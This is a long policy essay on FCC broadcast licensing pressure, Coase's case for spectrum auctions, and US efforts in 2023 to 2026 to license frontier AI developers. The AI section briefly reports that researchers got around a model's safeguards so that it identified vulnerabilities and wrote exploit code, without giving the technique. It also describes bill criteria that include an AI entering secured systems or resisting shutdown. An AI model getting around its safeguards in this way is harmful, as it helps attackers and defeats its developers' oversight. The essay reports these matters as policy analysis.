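Carr argues that broadcasters use a valuable public resource for free and owe the public something in return. The FCC's notice described them as "trustees of the nation's airwaves" and quoted a 1978 Supreme Court decision about the physical scarcity of frequencies. Media Confidential's *Early License Reviews* (2026) reports that Carr says the Court has held that enforcing public-interest duties is not censorship.

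Critics answer that the relevant shortage in *Red Lion* was of ways to reach the public. In 1969 most American homes relied on a few television stations, but viewers can now watch Kimmel's monologue on YouTube, which needs no broadcast license. *TF Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026), a filing by the technology policy group TechFreedom, argues that even if the public owns the airwaves, the government does not own a broadcaster's speech. It also calls the public-interest standard "hopelessly vague" and says that the FCC should bring an ordinary enforcement case if it has evidence of discrimination.

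Carr is right that *Red Lion* still binds the lower courts. Two stations can't use the same channel in the same city, and ABC's stations pay nothing for exclusive use of theirs. That may justify requiring something of them, such as children's programs or emergency warnings. But the critics are right that the shortage of channels no longer lets a handful of owners decide who is heard in public debate.

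ABC can win without settling that dispute. In *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court let the FCC make a station carry a reply, which is very different from punishing a network for a joke. The 1943 ruling on network contracts did not extend to choosing among applicants by their political views. In 1984 the Court struck down a ban on editorials by public stations that received federal grants, so accepting a government benefit does not mean accepting every condition on speech.

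### Pressure without revocation

The FCC is unlikely to take away ABC's licenses. It would have to invite public comments, hold a hearing before an administrative law judge and defend its decision in court, according to an FCC document. The hearing alone could take months or years. The Media Law Resource Center's *Jimmy Kimmel Two* describes no serious threat that ABC would lose, but emphasizes how much time and money an investigation takes. ABC had produced more than 11,000 pages for the FCC before it had to apply for renewal, according to WABC-TV's *WABC TV Objection to Unlawful Early Renewal*.

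A small risk of losing a license can outweigh the value of a program. If a station is worth $500 million and its owner sees a 1 percent chance of losing it, the expected loss is $5 million, far more than one interview is likely to earn. The FCC argued that a company as rich as Disney could not be intimidated. AliKhan disagreed, reasoning that a threat to the whole business would make any broadcaster of ordinary firmness, "wealthy or not", hesitate.

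Delaying a license renewal also puts pressure on a broadcaster. The license stays in force while the renewal is pending, but the FCC does not usually approve a sale during that time, and investors may worry. In *Opposition to Petitions to Deny*, a filing for the advocacy group Free Press, Turner and Wood (2026) argue that the threat continues even if the commission never reaches a decision. Around the start of 1973, during the Watergate scandal, allies of President Nixon challenged the licenses of two Florida television stations owned by the Washington Post's parent company. Katharine Graham, the paper's publisher, later wrote that the company's share price fell by almost half within weeks and that the defense cost more than $1 million. The company kept both licenses, and the *Post* kept reporting on Watergate.

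The power to approve mergers gives the FCC more influence, because a company that wants to buy stations needs the agency's consent by a certain date. When Nexstar dropped Kimmel's show, it had agreed to buy TEGNA, another large station owner, for $6.2 billion. Carr said publicly that he hoped other broadcasters would follow Nexstar's lead. Nexstar and TEGNA applied for consent in November 2025, as the FCC (2026) told an appeals court, and the Media Bureau approved the deal in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on March 19. The commission's majority favored larger station groups anyway, so the approval does not show that Nexstar obtained it by dropping Kimmel. But a company in Nexstar's position had little reason to defy the chairman. Brookings' *The Trump FCC is leveraging public trust for political gain* describes this as forcing broadcasters to choose between free speech and their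 business interests.

Stations that the FCC has not investigated also face uncertainty. The head of the National Association of Broadcasters warned of "significant uncertainty" after the ABC order, according to Radio World's *LeGeyt Says FCC License Action Creates “Significant Uncertainty”*. UA.News' *Carr vows continued pressure on broadcasters after ABC court win* reports that the commission has also revived a policy against distorting the news and may apply the equal-opportunities rule to talk shows. Station owners can't easily tell in advance which interviews would break such rules.

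ABC's own decisions are the clearest evidence that the pressure worked. In February 2026 the FCC began investigating ABC's daytime talk show *The View* under the equal-opportunities rule, and Disney declared in court that no candidate for office had appeared on the show since. ABC also put Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Texas Democrat running for office, on YouTube instead of television. Disney is a party to the lawsuit, but anyone can check who has appeared on *The View*.

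## Coase's critique and the move to spectrum auctions, 1951 to 2026

Since 1951, critics of American radio regulation have proposed selling channels to the highest bidder. The FCC began doing this in 1994, mostly for mobile phone service, but most major television stations still use channels that the government gave away. ABC's stations, for example, pay the government nothing for the exclusive use of their channels.

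### Herzel's proposal

The FCC had just chosen CBS's color television system over RCA's when Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, proposed that it lease channels to the highest bidders and let them choose the system. His proposal appeared in *"Public Interest" and the Market in Color Television Regulation* (1951), a comment in the university's law review. According to *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009), Herzel got the idea from Abba Lerner's *The Economics of Control*, a book about how a socialist state could use prices. Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the FCC, objected that a market would work only if competition in electronics was nearly perfect.

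### Coase's argument

Eight years later, the economist Ronald Coase took up Herzel's idea in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). He began with the Supreme Court's claim in the 1943 network case that the government had to regulate radio because only a limited number of stations could operate. Coase replied that land, labor and capital are also scarce, but they usually go to whoever will pay the most, without a commission comparing the applicants.

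Radio seemed different because one station could interfere with another's signal. Coase treated this as an ordinary conflict between two people who want to use the same thing. He compared it to an 1879 English case in which a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor next door. Stopping the machinery helped the doctor but harmed the confectioner. In the same way, protecting one station from interference harms the station that has to stop transmitting. Coase therefore thought the government should try "to maximize output" rather than minimize interference. Hardly anyone would want it to eliminate interference by licensing only one station.

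If the law defined what each station owned, one owner could buy out another or pay it to reduce its transmitting power. A court had begun to define such rights in the Oak Leaves case, but the Radio Act replaced them with free licenses. These were valuable, so applicants hired lawyers and sought political help to get them. If five equally strong applicants want a license worth $1 million, each has a one-in-five chance and might spend up to $200,000 on its case. Together they could spend the license's entire value without improving anyone's reception. Hazlett and colleagues give the example of Lyndon Johnson, who cultivated the FCC's chairman and staff while he was a congressman and whose wife acquired valuable stations.

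### Two stations on one channel

Suppose stations A and B, in neighboring cities, use the same channel in the evening. One can broadcast alone, both can broadcast and put up with the interference, or both can install directional antennas that weaken their signals toward each other, at a combined cost of $25,000 a year.

| Evening use of the channel | A earns | B earns | Antennas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
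| A alone | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| B alone | $0 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Both, ordinary antennas | $40,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| Both, directional antennas | $90,000 | $50,000 | −$25,000 | $115,000 |

If A owns the channel, B can offer to pay for the antennas, which leaves B $25,000 of its $50,000. A would lose $10,000 in earnings, so any payment to A between $10,000 and $25,000 makes both better off. If B owns the channel, A can pay for the antennas and have $65,000 left. B would lose $10,000, so the two can agree on a payment to B between $10,000 and $65,000. Both stations end up on the air with directional antennas whoever owned the channel first, and ownership affects only which station pays the other. The best arrangement still leaves some interference, since each station earns $10,000 less than it would alone.

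This result depends on cheap bargaining. Suppose lawyers and engineers charge $20,000 to arrange the deal. If A owns the channel, the deal adds only $15,000 to the total, which is less than the fee, so the stations don't make it and B stays off the air. If B owns the channel, the deal adds $55,000, so they still make it. The number of stations people can hear now depends on who owns the channel first.

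Extra parties cause similar trouble. If B also needed consent from six small stations, and each held out for $3,000, their demands would exceed the $15,000 gain. Vague rights can also obstruct a deal. If A had a right to protection from "material interference" but nobody had settled how to measure it, B might refuse to pay for permission it did not think it needed. The table also counts only the stations' earnings. Thousands of listeners have a stake in the outcome but would find it very hard to join the negotiations.

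The economist George Stigler later gave the name "Coase theorem" to the result that holds when bargaining costs nothing. Coase was more interested in what happens when bargaining is expensive, a question he developed in his 1960 article, *The Problem of Social Cost*. He answered Smythe that regulation also costs money and regulators make mistakes, so an imperfect market might still do better. That is a fair standard, but it does not by itself show that the market does better. Hazlett and colleagues, who strongly support Coase, acknowledge that he relied mainly on theory and had not studied alternative systems in detail.

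Policymakers did not act on the proposal for decades. When Coase testified at the FCC in 1959, Commissioner Philip Cross asked him whether it was "all a big joke". The Rand Corporation commissioned a detailed plan from Coase and two colleagues in 1962, then withheld it until 1995 because it feared the political reaction. In 1977 two commissioners gave auctions the same odds as "the Easter Bunny in the Preakness", a horse race.

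### Hearings and lotteries

Until the 1980s, the FCC normally chose between rival applicants by comparing them at a hearing. The Supreme Court had required this in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), because granting one of two conflicting applications would make a later hearing for the other meaningless. For broadcast stations, the commission favored applicants who owned no other media and planned to run the station themselves. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit rejected the preference for owner-managers as arbitrary, because the FCC had no good evidence that such owners ran better stations, and a winner could soon sell to someone else.

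The procedure worked no better for cellular telephone service. Applicants for a city proposed similar systems, so small differences could decide the outcome. According to the trade publication RCR Wireless, one applicant won the commission's approval in Los Angeles because it had proposed 24 cells, the small areas each served by one transmitter, and its rival had proposed 23.

In 1981 Congress let the FCC hold lotteries instead. Applicants still had to file engineering plans and show that they were qualified, but consultants sold them the paperwork. The FCC received hundreds of thousands of applications for 1,468 cellular licenses, more than a hundred for each. Hazlett and colleagues report that a warehouse holding the documents collapsed, and they estimate that the waste was between $500 million and $1 billion.

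Many winners never meant to run a telephone company. One group won the license for Cape Cod and promptly sold it to Southwestern Bell for $41 million. Resale moved licenses to companies that could use them, as Coase would have predicted, but the public received none of the sale price. Assembling a network from many small licenses also took years of separate deals.

According to an FCC letter from the late 1990s, awarding a license took an average of 720 days by hearing, 412 by lottery and 233 by auction. The FCC was promoting its own program, and the figures cover different services, so the gap is only a rough measure of the improvement. The figures also exclude the time needed to make a band available, which the commission itself found took six to thirteen years, according to Hazlett.

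### The auction law of 1993

Members of Congress who supervised the FCC resisted auctions through the 1980s. Senator Daniel Inouye thought it was wrong to sell a limited public resource to the highest bidder. Hazlett and colleagues suspect that these members also wanted to keep their influence over who got licenses. But cellular service was becoming more valuable than broadcasting, the lotteries had embarrassed the government, and Congress needed money to reduce the deficit. In August 1993, Congress authorized auctions in a budget law.

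The law directed the FCC to promote competition, rural service and a variety of license holders, and to recover some of the spectrum's value for the public. It also barred the commission from basing a finding of public interest solely or mainly on expected revenue, as the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026) notes. Congress itself, however, has repeatedly ordered auctions to pay for other programs.

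The economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee helped design the simultaneous multiple-round auction that the FCC adopted. If licenses were sold one at a time, a company that wanted both Chicago and Milwaukee would have to bid on Chicago before it knew what Milwaukee would cost. The FCC instead offers all the licenses together. In each round, companies can raise the highest bid on any license by at least a set amount, and the FCC publishes the results before the next round. A company that doesn't keep bidding for enough spectrum loses the right to bid for as much later, which stops it from waiting to see what others do. Bidding stays open on every license until a round passes with no new bids on any of them.

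Bidders can therefore switch to another license when one becomes too expensive. But a company could still bid more for the Chicago license than it was worth on its own, expecting to win Milwaukee as well, and then lose Milwaukee.

The first auction ran from July 25 to 29, 1994. Ten national paging licenses sold for $617 million after 47 rounds, according to the FCC's *Completed Spectrum Auctions*. The auction of 99 mobile phone licenses that followed ended in March 1995 after 112 rounds and raised $7.0 billion. In 1997 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the sales authorized in 1993 would bring in $27 billion through 2002, including $8 billion already collected by the end of 1996. That total was far more than the office or almost anyone else had predicted when the law passed.

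The FCC sometimes had trouble collecting the money. In a 1996 auction reserved for smaller companies, it let winners pay in installments. They bid $10.1 billion, but the largest winner, NextWave, went bankrupt. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that bankruptcy law prevented the FCC from canceling NextWave's licenses for nonpayment. By then the spectrum had gone largely unused for years, so a high bid did not guarantee quick service.

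By August 2023 the FCC had held 100 auctions and raised more than $233 billion (FCC 2023). That money came from the companies that bought licenses and from their customers, so it doesn't measure how much the public gained. The stronger evidence for auctions is that they ended the mass applications seen under lotteries and usually gave licenses to companies ready to build networks.

### The lapse and the return of auctions

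Congress let the FCC's general auction authority expire on March 9, 2023, after failing to agree on an extension. The commission had already auctioned licenses in the 2.5 GHz band but concluded that it could no longer issue the rest of them, and Congress had to pass a special law to release them. In March 2024 the FCC asked for ideas on assigning its unsold spectrum without auctions, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Seeks Comment on Assigning Available Spectrum to the Public* (2024). Companies could still buy licenses from each other.

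The lapse lasted almost 28 months, until Congress restored the auction authority on July 4, 2025. The law extended it through September 2034 and ordered the government to make 800 megahertz of spectrum available for commercial wireless service. The Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2026) reports expected receipts of more than $85 billion. Congress excluded two bands that important government systems use, so price did not determine whether those systems or mobile phones would use them.

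In June 2026 the FCC sold 200 leftover mobile licenses for $3.57 billion, under separate authority that Congress had granted in December 2024. It had issued 199 of them by August 26, about nine weeks after bidding ended, according to the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Grants Auction 113 Licenses* (2026).

A much larger sale, of 160 MHz between 3.98 and 4.14 GHz, will begin on April 27, 2027. *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the agency expects to raise $30 billion to $60 billion. Satellite companies that now use the band estimate that moving will cost them $4.33 billion, which the government will reimburse from the proceeds. They can also receive up to $6.3 billion from the winning bidders for leaving quickly, and airlines could receive $5.7 billion to replace equipment. The owner of WIBO in Chicago, by contrast, got nothing when the radio commission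 closed its station. Compensating existing users is expensive, but it gives them less reason to fight a change.

### The broadcast exception

The 1993 law allowed auctions mainly for services that charged subscribers, which excluded radio and television. In 1997 Congress extended auctions to new commercial broadcast stations, but by then owners had long since taken the best channels in the large cities. The FCC offered a discount to bidders who owned few or no other media outlets, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

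Congress did not make existing station owners bid to keep their channels. The FCC can no longer compare a station seeking renewal with a rival applicant, so nobody can offer the government more for ABC's New York channel. Many current owners bought their stations from previous owners. Charging them again would have cost them much of their investment, and they had the political power to prevent it.

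The 1997 law also exempted noncommercial educational stations, which could seldom outbid commercial companies, from auctions. It did the same for the second channels that existing television stations received free for digital broadcasts. The television stations had to return one of their two channels when they stopped analog broadcasting, and the FCC sold much of the returned spectrum to mobile carriers.

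In 2016 and 2017 the FCC bought channels back from television stations by offering their owners gradually falling prices, while mobile carriers bid for the spectrum this would free. The carriers bid $19.6 billion (Fortune, 2017), and about $10 billion of that went to 175 stations. The trade fit Coase's argument, since the spectrum moved to buyers who valued it more. But the government had originally given the channels away, so the public recovered only part of the price.

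### Wealthy bidders and civic value

The most common objection to auctions is that rich companies win. In the June 2026 sale, Verizon bid $3.16 billion, about 89 percent of the total, according to Telecompetitor's list of winners. Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T together accounted for more than 99 percent. RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* cites an earlier FCC count that looks much better for small companies, in which 484 of 608 winners were "designated entities", a category that included small businesses. But that count gives a company with one rural license the same weight as a national carrier, and winning an auction did not keep NextWave, a small company, from going bankrupt.

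Hearings also favored the wealthy, as the dispute over WENR showed. A newcomer with a good plan may find it easier to borrow money for an auction than to match an established station's record.

The objection is more serious when a company bids to keep competitors out. Suppose the only carrier in a region earns $100 million a year, and that if a rival entered, each would earn $40 million. The rival would pay up to $40 million a year for a second license, but the existing carrier would pay up to $60 million to prevent competition, so it would outbid the rival and remain a monopoly. An auction therefore needs limits on how much spectrum one company can hold, and the FCC has imposed such limits in various forms.

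Bids also leave out benefits that nobody pays the station for, such as a better-informed electorate. Coase's supporters answer that the government can attach conditions to a license before selling it, or subsidize a service directly. Either would make the cost clearer than a vague promise at a hearing. But a legislature may never provide the subsidy, and reserving licenses is harder when every license given away reduces revenue. Neenan reports that for the 2027 sale, the FCC declined to let tribes first apply for free licenses covering their lands.

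A high price also does not address the fear of monopoly that Moss and Fein found in the 1920s debates. Ownership limits can, but then the government is again judging who may hold a license.

### Bands without licenses

In 1985 the FCC opened several bands to low-power communications devices that needed no individual license. Wi-Fi later used two of these bands. Manufacturers must show that a device meets limits on power and other emissions, and then anyone can buy and operate it. Users get no protection from one another's interference and must not interfere with licensed services.

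This works because a home router's weak signal travels only a short distance and Wi-Fi devices wait for a clear channel before transmitting. The same approach would have done little to prevent interference among the 5,000-watt stations of the 1920s.

Some of Coase's followers oppose setting spectrum aside for unlicensed use, but *Coase and WiFi* (2015), from the technology policy group ITIF, argues that his reasoning supports unlicensed use as well as exclusive rights. If every household owned a piece of the airwaves, a person setting up a router might have to bargain with dozens of neighbors over trivial amounts of interference. Letting everyone transmit under the same limits avoids that bargaining.

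Hazlett and colleagues object that an unlicensed band still depends on government rules and has no owner who could shift it to a better use. That is true, and without a price it is hard to know whether a band is worth more for Wi-Fi or for mobile carriers. But the lack of a price also makes it easy for a budget office to undervalue Wi-Fi, since giving a band to unlicensed users raises no money for the Treasury.

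### What auctions left in place

| Feature of the 1927 Act | Auctioned mobile licenses | Established television stations |
|---|---|---|
| Officials compare the merits of applicants | Highest qualified bidder wins | No comparison with rivals at renewal |
| Government gives licenses away | Winner pays | Government has not charged for the channel |
| License is temporary and is not ownership | Kept, usually with terms of 10 to 15 years | Kept, with terms of 8 years |
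| Government decides how each band is used | Kept, but holders have wide choice of technology and services | Kept, with narrower rules |
| Government must approve transfers | Kept | Kept |

Auctions therefore changed how the government chose among applicants more than they changed the licensing system itself. Coase had recognized that selling a license would change little if the government still dictated how its holder could use the frequency. Much of the later gain in mobile service came from looser rules on use. Hazlett points out that Apple needed no spectrum license to launch the iPhone in 2007 because it could make a deal with a carrier that already had flexible licenses.

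Coase also hoped that bidding would reduce political favoritism, and it removed the FCC's discretion over who won a new mobile license. But the commission still had to approve later sales of licenses. In July 2025, while T-Mobile was waiting for consent to buy most of UScellular's wireless business, including some of its spectrum, it told Chairman Carr that it was ending its diversity programs. The FCC approved the deal within days. It might have done so anyway, but T-Mobile still had reason to please the chairman, even though it had paid billions for licenses at auction.

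## Proposals and practice of licensing AI developers, 2023 to 2026

No federal statute requires a company to get a license before it trains or releases an AI model. For eighteen days in June 2026, however, the Commerce Department required Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, to get a license before letting foreigners use its two newest models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the requirement under a law written for exports, ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing of AI. Hoover, when he was Commerce Secretary, had similarly tried to regulate broadcasting under a law written for ships.

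### What an AI license would cover

A broadcaster needed permission to transmit, whereas a government might license several of an AI developer's activities. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides these into setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for its data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could also license the company itself as a fit operator and attach conditions to everything it did afterwards.

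A license required only for release may come too late, because a foreign government could steal the model from a badly protected data center before anyone applies to release it. But an official deciding whether to allow training must do so before anybody knows what the model will be able to do. For an open-weight model, release is the last point at which a license can do much, since anyone can copy the model afterwards.

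A licensing law must also define which developers need a license, so that it does not cover students training small models. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer can estimate that number before training, but it is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is. Tests of a model's capabilities are more relevant, but they can't be run until the model exists. A revenue threshold is the easiest to check, but would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

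Smith's suggested conditions include protecting the model from theft, testing it during training and before release, and monitoring its use. He admits that the science of testing is "very much in its infancy", so an agency might have to grant or refuse a license on weak evidence. As with radio, sanctions could include fines and loss of the license.

### From Altman's testimony to the order of June 2

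On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license of a company that broke its safety standards. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework that proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models, on condition that they test their models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents.

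Congress did not enact the framework. Biden's order the following month required developers to provide information but not to wait for permission, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Licensing came up again in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it.

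Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was much milder. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would identify these models using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. Section 3 ends by disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

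That disclaimer only prevents officials from reading section 3 as authority for a licensing system. Section 5 preserves any powers departments already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

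Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on the evening of June 12. It required "an individually-validated license" before the company exported either model to any country or transferred it to any foreign person, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

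Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim was specific enough for others to check. Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence against it.

The two sides settled the matter by negotiation. In a second letter, on June 26, Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos to organizations on an approved list without a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests.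 The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, computing power to test them and prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards.

Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In his final letter, he reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic was then somewhat like an early broadcaster on a short license, except that a broadcaster's license stated its conditions and expiry date.

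### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on June 26. Instead, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had requested this, and Altman called it "bad news". OpenAI described the arrangement as a "short-term step", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

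In early August the administration reportedly completed the framework Trump had ordered in June, but did not publish it. On September 29 Trump and leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press reported that Trump presented it as a way for the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

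*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this amounts to licensing because the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without explicit authority from Congress. It adds that because the framework is secret, a president could favor a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

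The administration says that developers take part voluntarily, and the text of the June 2 order supports this. OpenAI would apparently have broken no law by ignoring the request about GPT-5.6. But two weeks earlier Commerce had forced a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Lutnick's word, "approve", also fits a licensing system better than a voluntary one.

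Commerce imposed a license on Anthropic in June, if a license is permission for an act that is otherwise illegal. The rest was pressure, which may have had much the same effect on OpenAI. It is harder to tell whether these measures amount to a system from one order, one request and a framework that the public cannot read. Hoover's regulation also depended on companies cooperating with an official whose legal powers were doubtful, but he published his conferences' recommendations and the list of wavelengths, so a station owner could see how others had fared. A developer preparing a new model in the autumn of 2026 could not look up what GPT-5.6 had done to win clearance.

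### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce require licenses for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, called a "deemed export". Commerce can impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. It has done this fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters usually concerned particular buyers, but Lutnick's covered every foreign person in the world.

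The letter gave two legal grounds. One was a provision for "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground hardly explains why Commerce cut off a software team in Canada.

A more basic problem is that a person who uses Fable never receives the model. The user sends questions and gets answers over the internet, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's computers. Mayer Brown notes that in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, so long as no technology or source code was transferred. A bill now in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, and the firm takes this as a sign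 that Commerce does not yet have that power. The bill is only modest evidence, because Congress has not passed it and legislators sometimes propose laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

Commerce could reply that using a model can amount to transferring it, because a rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds the argument weak. Export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable form as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

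In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic and called the legal authority plausible. He has also suggested that a particular answer from a model might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. But the letter applied to the models as a whole and identified no such answers. Commerce would have had a much stronger case if it had restricted copies of the weights, or access by customers linked to Chinese intelligence.

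Export law also has a gap for open-weight models. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written during the Biden administration, explains that the rules generally do not cover software that its owner has made available to everyone without restriction. Commerce could therefore stop Anthropic from serving foreign customers more easily than it could stop another company from publishing a similar model for anyone to download. The memorandum concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

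### No ruling from the courts

The 1912 Act clearly covered broadcasting stations, but the D.C. court held in the Intercity case that Hoover could not refuse them licenses. Lutnick's difficulty was instead that the export law, which clearly lets Commerce refuse a license, may not cover the use of a model.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a California company whose Canadian developers lost access to Fable, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped its suit by July 7 (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Intercity needed fifteen months to win its appeal, so courts may never rule on orders that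 last eighteen days, even if Commerce issues several.

Anthropic did not join Legion's suit and was instead thanking the administration for its help in resolving the dispute, which made sense because it wanted its products back quickly. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate decision to exclude its models from the military supply chain. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in that case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. That ruling concerns what the military may refuse to buy, so it does not settle whether Commerce can control who uses a model.

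Congress exempted most export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a company challenging one in the future would mainly have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security.

Members of Congress had little more success in getting an explanation. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what legal authority the department had relied on and requested its technical evaluations and criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global,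 2026).

### What the bills would authorize

A licensing law makes it illegal to release a model until an official approves it. An audit or reporting law lets the developer release the model while officials learn more about it, and a blocking or shutdown power lets the developer proceed until an official orders it to stop. If an agency takes 60 days to decide, the developer loses 60 days of sales under a licensing law and none under the others. An agency with a small staff could therefore delay the whole industry under a licensing law, or miss a dangerous model under the alternatives.

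The leading federal proposals of 2026 mostly avoid licensing:

| Proposal | Main powers and duties | License before release? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, incident reports and outside audits; emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model | No |
| Senate draft | Duty to design against catastrophic risks; government power to block a release | No, as reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut systems down; government can order it after certain catastrophes | No |
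| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on releasing superintelligence; pause in advanced development until a new agency exists | No; release banned |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on June 4. The draft covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these companies would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would have required licenses for the auditors but not for the developers.

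The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would be broader than the June export order, which formally restricted only foreigners, but the test for using it would be much harder to meet. The June draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, through certain means such as a cyberattack. The Amazon technique would hardly have met that definition if Anthropic was right that older models could do the same things.

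Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to block certain models that the government judges unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests. If the government had to finish testing each advanced model before its release, developers would in effect need permission to release it, even if the law did not call it that.

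Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act covers systems already in use. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents, so the act would do little to prevent the first such incident.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their criteria for superintelligence include whether a system can speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorization and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Companies already use AI to speed up their research, so the ban's reach depends heavily on whether a system must meet all the criteria or only some. A new agency might eventually license developers, but until it existed the law would stop their most advanced work.

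### After the November elections

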